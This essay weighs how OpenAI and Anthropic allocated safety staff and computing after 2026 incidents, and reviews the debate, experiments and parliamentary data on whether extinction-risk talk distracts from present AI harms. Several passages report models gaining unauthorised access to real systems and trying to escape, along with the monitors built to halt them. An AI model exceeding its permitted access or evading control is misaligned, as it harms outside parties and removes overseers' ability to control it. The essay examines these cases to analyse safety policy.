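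This could well be an improvement, because specialists who work beside the people training a model may spot a problem months before a separate team would. Constantin objects that no single team now sees all the risks together. A head of preparedness could have moved three testers from biology to cybersecurity when the need was urgent, whereas three leaders who each answer for one risk will tend to resist giving up their own staff. Jain would then have to decide which risk needs the staff most, in addition to a head of safety's other duties.

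Others worried about the timing. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Altman had told employees to cut back on "side quests", Engadget reported. Axios reported that the head of safety systems, the head of ethics and two other senior people who had worked on safety or alignment had recently left. One source described to the Financial Times "a bubbling sense of anxiety that they're not focused enough on the ball". None of this shows that fewer people now work on any particular risk, and neither OpenAI nor its critics have given numbers.

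The three leaders' areas are exactly the three Tracked Categories, which is some of the clearest evidence that OpenAI's framework affects how it organises its staff. The spokesperson named nobody responsible for the Research Categories. One of these, undermining safeguards, is closer to what went wrong in July, and OpenAI's alignment researchers presumably work on it.

### Anthropic's engineers

Anthropic has said that it moved around 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, while OpenAI has not said how many engineers it moved. Anthropic researchers who normally worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, took on security and safeguard work. Product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria.

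Anthropic disclosed the move on 31 August, a month after reporting that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents. But Gizmodo reported that the move began in early April, at about the time Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model to the public because of cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic called it a company-wide effort to harden its defences, "superseding other work (including research) where necessary". Concern about what a model could do therefore seems to have come before any public incident, though this does not show that a formal threshold required the move.

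If all 150 engineers moved at the start of April and stayed until the end of August, they did about 62 years of work between them. That is a large commitment, but it is hard to say what it was for, because some of the engineers may have worked on reliability, which can simply mean keeping a service online. The number is also hard to interpret without knowing how many product engineers Anthropic had, since 150 would be 15% of 1,000 but only 5% of 3,000.

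The pauses in testing and training were more directly connected to the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the three incidents to a misconfigured environment run by another organisation, where models were working without cyber safeguards for a test. Afterwards Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests of them. It also paused riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, OODA Loop reported. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, but some risky environments still awaited manual review or better monitoring.

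Anthropic told Axios that the pauses in training gave it time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolation of its test systems. Like OpenAI, it built a tool to stop models that try to escape. Fortune says the tool ends the task and alerts a person. The pause in outside evaluations meant that, for a time, fewer people were measuring the risk that had caused the alarm. The pause was probably still right, because running a test that might attack a stranger's computer is worse than delaying it.

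Anthropic's tests had failed in another way. The company admitted that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a deliberately faulty hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Anthropic could have created such a test before the incidents but added it only afterwards, which suggests that experience changed its testing programme in a way that earlier planning had not.

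### How much effort each risk gets

OpenAI's announcements do not include a breakdown of how much of its safety work goes to cyberattacks, biological weapons, discrimination, or effects on users' mental health. In 2023 it promised a fifth of its computing power to safety work on superintelligence. The same post said that other work covered misuse, economic disruption, disinformation, bias, addiction and overreliance, but gave no figure for any of them. In its posts of August and September 2026, OpenAI described new spending on monitoring and security but did not compare it with spending on other harms.

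The monitoring OpenAI announced in August probably does little for mental health. Its investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destruction and attempts to defeat safeguards. A chatbot that encouraged a lonely teenager to depend on it would do none of these things. OpenAI works on such harms in other ways. According to Business Today, it launched ChatGPT for Teens, with parental controls. The launch shows that a harm can get some resources without a place in the Preparedness Framework, but not how many people worked on it.

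Even a company that wanted to publish the share of resources it gives each risk would find some of its work hard to assign. Suppose it uses 100 units of computing power on safety: 60 on monitoring models for any dangerous action, 25 on cyber tests and 15 on biological tests. It could truthfully report cybersecurity's share as 25% if it puts monitoring in a separate category, or as 85% if it counts all the monitoring as cybersecurity.

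Staff numbers and computing power, with general safeguards listed separately, would be a much better measure of developers' priorities than published papers. Papers would be easier for outsiders to count, but the count could be badly misleading. Ten scientists studying how models represent ideas might publish 20 papers in a year, while 60 engineers who investigate abuse publish none. Security work is especially likely to go unpublished.

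### Thresholds or incidents

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic may have directed resources as they did because their models had reached a dangerous level of capability, or because something had gone wrong in public. The table sorts OpenAI's measures by what the company said about them.

| Measure | Main cause, by OpenAI's account |
|---|---|
| Stopping research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | The July incident |
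| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | The incident, with added urgency from Astra |
| Compulsory monitoring for models at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above | Both |
| Monitoring of all other internal use of Astra with tools | The Critical threshold |
| Limits on access to Astra's cyber abilities | The Critical threshold |

The measures attributed to the incident cover many models, while those attributed to the threshold mostly concern Astra. This difference makes sense, since the threshold identified one model that needed special care, whereas the incident revealed a weakness in the research systems that every model used. OpenAI had not found that weakness by following its framework. The incident may also have shaped the response to the threshold. OpenAI had never specified what safeguards a Critical model would need, and when it had to choose them in August, its staff had just spent several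 weeks repairing the failures of July.

Biology gives clearer evidence for the role of thresholds. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* notes that OpenAI took the same approach in 2025, when its models began to show advanced biological abilities. No known attack seems to have forced that decision. Anthropic's move in April also looks more like a response to concern about capability than to bad publicity, though the company may have known about problems it had not yet disclosed.

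The superalignment team's experience is a reason to doubt both accounts. OpenAI had publicly described the team's subject as a possible cause of human extinction, which is about as high a priority as a company can state, yet the team could not get enough processors. It had no threshold that could stop a product launch, no incident that had embarrassed anyone, and, after November 2023, no powerful executive to argue for it. Any of the three might have made a difference.

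These cases can't settle the question, because nearly all the evidence comes from the companies or from people who had fallen out with them. A developer chooses which decisions to announce and how to explain them, usually afterwards, and it has an interest in presenting fixes it was forced to make as planned. If a model crossed a threshold and no team received more staff, the company would have little reason to publish that. Former employees have their own reasons to emphasise neglect. Outsiders could not even agree on whether the Preparedness team still existed.

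Less than a month after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also concluded that Astra might be Critical, so nobody can observe the effect of either event alone. The months from February to early July 2026 would be a better test, because OpenAI had by then rated its models High in cybersecurity but its agents had not yet attacked Hugging Face. If the company published its cybersecurity staff and computing power for January and June, a large rise would be good evidence that thresholds influence where resources go. Little change by June, followed by a jump in August, would suggest that OpenAI had needed either a higher threshold or a public failure before it added resources.

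## Whether attention to one AI risk draws it from another

Some critics of AI companies argue that talk of human extinction distracts people from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation and the exploitation of workers. If they are right, ranking a catastrophic risk first hurts work on other risks even before anyone moves money. The claim can apply to public concern or to how institutions use their time, staff and money. Researchers have tested the effect on public concern in experiments, but there is much less evidence on institutions.

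### The dispute of 2023

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center announced it on 30 May 2023 in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

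The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement puts extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war, but does not compare it with bias or job loss. In the preamble, the Center acknowledged that people were already discussing many "important and urgent risks from AI", and said it wanted to make the most severe ones easier to talk about.

Two months earlier, on 31 March, DAIR (2023), a research institute, had published a statement making the distraction argument. "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, was by the same researchers. They were replying to an open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The researchers called it "dangerous to distract ourselves" with fantasies of an AI utopia or apocalypse. They objected that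 the letter addressed none of three continuing harms: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products produce.

Emily Bender, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", later answered the Statement with Alex Hanna in Scientific American. They accused corporate laboratories of using pseudoscientific reports to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the editorial as arguing that the doomsday story encourages nations to race each other and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

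Another early reply, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published on fast.ai, objected that global priorities should be urgent as well as important. It added that industry leaders who believed their current systems might kill everyone should shut down their data centres immediately. This is a good challenge to the companies, but a distant danger can also be urgent if preventing it takes many years.

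### Does the argument hold up?

Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction argument into steps. According to the argument, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. Each of these effects then draws attention away from present harms.

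A paper co-written by Risto Uuk finds little support for most steps in the argument that attention to catastrophic AI risk draws it from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear of catastrophe. Politicians also kept working on present harms. President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement, and California's governor signed bills on deepfakes in the same year that he vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so the paper does not come from a neutral source, though readers can check its reasoning.

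The weak point in this defence is that attention to present harms can grow and still be lower than it would otherwise have been. Suppose a legislature spends eight hours on bias one year and nine the next, after extinction has become widely discussed. If it would otherwise have spent eight hours again, talk of extinction may have added an hour. If it would have spent 14, because ChatGPT had increased interest in AI, talk of extinction may have reduced the time spent on bias by five hours. The legislature's records would show the same rise from eight hours to nine in both cases.

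Some of the evidence is out of date, because Trump has revoked Biden's executive order on AI and California's SB 53 covers only catastrophic risk. But the White House cited free speech when it told NIST to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its AI risk framework, so official attention to present harms can fall for reasons unrelated to concern about extinction.

The opposite claim, that attention to present harms draws attention from catastrophic ones, has fewer open defenders. Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, comes closest to making it in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, where he says that critics such as *Nature*'s editors want to push existential risk aside in favour of discussing immediate risks. He objects that the editors lacked the expertise to dismiss the warnings, which they compared to "a magician's sleight of hand". He argues that because wrongly ignoring a danger to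 everyone would be so harmful, people who want to set it aside should have to meet a much higher standard of proof. Price does not try to measure whether attention to present harms has reduced work on catastrophic ones, and he recommends that the same community deal with both.

Both complaints assume that attention is limited. Blake Richards and three colleagues made this assumption explicit in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, arguing that people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. In *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues instead that someone who starts to worry about one danger from AI will often become more worried about others.

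Whether two risks compete also depends on the remedy. A rule requiring developers to disclose how they built a model could help people investigating either bias or dangerous capabilities. But removing biased and toxic material from training data might do little to prevent an existential catastrophe, as Swoboda and colleagues concede. A team with resources for only one project would then have to choose which risk to address.

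### The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi

The best evidence on public worry comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in all:

- Study 1, in February, had 3,000 participants in the United States.
- Study 2, in May, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.
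- Study 3, in June, had 4,800 in the United States.

Hoes and Gilardi recruited the participants through Prolific, a paid survey platform, balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and let nobody take part twice. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. A second group read five about immediate dangers, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

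Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1 they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi decided this question might mix up an outcome's probability with its size, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. They asked all three questions again in Study 3.

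The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings. The adjusted P-value measures how easily chance could explain a result, after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without the correction, about three would pass the usual 0.05 threshold by chance if none were true.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P |
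|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
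| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risks. Six of the seven ratings for immediate harm also rose, when they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. Only one of the six rises was statistically clear.

The exception is the rated impact of immediate harm in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In Study 3, which had more participants and asked each to rate every statement rather than one from each category, the rating rose slightly. The margin of error in Study 3 is roughly 0.3 points either way, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. The simple average of the two studies is a fall of about 0.16 points. A small distraction effect on this question is therefore possible, and the paper's title is less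 accurate than the finding in its body that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

### What the result means for public concern

One more newspaper story about AI causing human extinction probably won't make readers stop caring about bias. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. In it, Hoes says that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

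The experiments measured participants' answers soon after they read five headlines, and years of coverage may have a different effect. By 2024 many participants had presumably already heard about the danger of extinction. If hearing about it had changed their priorities in 2023, the change would have affected the control group too, and the experiments could not have detected it.

The ratings are also a poor guide to how people would divide a budget. Participants gave existential and immediate risks about the same score for impact, although the end of humanity would be far worse than any biased hiring system. They could also raise every score at once, without having to choose between risks. A better test of priorities would require a choice, as the Delphi study did by limiting experts to three top concerns. Hoes and Gilardi included rankings in their first two studies, but they based their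 conclusion about distraction on the ratings and left rankings out of the third study.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and communications organisations, argue that elites and institutions influence policy more than public opinion does when the public pays little attention to an issue. They add that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that concern about AI rises when people hear about its effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, campaigners who fear a catastrophe might gain more from public attention to present harms than they would lose.

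### Time, money and staff

Hoes and Gilardi's results don't show how institutions divide limited time, money and staff among AI risks. Survey participants can raise their ratings of two worries at once, but a parliamentary committee with 40 hours for hearings on AI can spend more time on both extinction and bias only by taking it from something else. Grant money and specialist staff are similarly fixed in the short run. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, also concludes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

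The 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain had a fixed agenda, and three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe. That left one for harms to democracy, rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues defend this emphasis by arguing that international meetings should concentrate on global dangers. That may be a good reason, but the other subjects still got less time at the summit.

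Even when total time is fixed, attention to one AI risk can grow without reducing attention to another, because the extra time could come from a subject unrelated to AI. Over time, fear of extinction might also persuade a government to create an institute that later studies fraud. But an existing institute can drop a subject much more quickly, as Britain's did with bias in 2025, though nobody has shown that talk of extinction caused that decision.

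### Parliaments, news coverage and grants

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to directly measure whether attention to one AI risk has displaced attention to another in parliaments, the news or funding. The closest is *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026), which covers 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. Chueri and Törnberg searched the speeches for words connected with AI and automation, then used a language model to pick out those that linked AI to work. The model's decisions matched a human coder's on 97.8% of the 538 speeches that both coded.

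AI's share of all speeches rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in the first four months of 2026, and the share of AI debate that concerned work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. AI debate on subjects other than work also grew, from about 0.87% to about 1.13% of all speeches.

| Share of all speeches | 2023 | January to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI and work | 0.19% | 0.57% |
| Other AI subjects | 0.87% | 1.13% |
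| All AI | 1.06% | 1.70% |

Speeches on AI and work tripled as a share of parliamentary debate, and the share on other AI subjects grew by about 30%, so the additional share came from subjects outside AI. This is evidence against the idea that AI risks always compete for a fixed amount of attention. It does not test the distraction claim, because Chueri and Törnberg did not count speeches about extinction, and a subject such as bias could have shrunk while the rest of the other AI subjects grew.

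More speeches about work don't necessarily mean more concern about harm to workers. Of the responses politicians proposed, 55.2% involved investing in AI or helping people adopt it, 21.8% regulation or restriction, 20.6% training, and 2.3% compensation for workers.

Studies of news coverage have found little evidence that extinction dominates it. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted the harms in news stories from around the world into six categories. Societal risks were the most common, and existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental ones. In Europe, existential risks came fourth. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* likewise found that journalists concentrate on tangible effects on society, and that they give misinformation more prominence than academic papers do. These rankings make it less plausible that news about existential risks distracts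 from other risks on a large scale, but they do not rule it out, because a subject in fifth place could still have taken space from the others.

American state legislators seem to pay even less attention to loss of control. *Regulating AI* (2026) compared state committee reports with research on human-computer interaction and related subjects. None of the reports discussed AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, though 48% of the research did. Overreliance on AI appeared in 27% of the reports and 32% of the research. This fits the complaint that legislators neglect catastrophic risks in favour of present ones, but they may have left catastrophic risks to the federal government.

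Evidence on grants is thinner still. In August 2023, three months after the Statement, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, $1.33 million over three years. Ford's 2021 grant to the League was $570,000 over five years, so the new grant provided nearly four times as much per year. But one funder with a long interest in civil rights cannot represent all funders, and the League might have received even more if there had been no discussion of extinction risk.

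Researchers could test displacement more directly with the speeches Chueri and Törnberg collected. They could label each speech about AI by the risks it mentions, such as extinction or bias, then check whether the number of speeches on bias fell below its earlier trend after events such as the Statement. To separate the effect of extinction talk from a general rise in interest in AI, they could compare parliaments that discussed extinction with those that did not.
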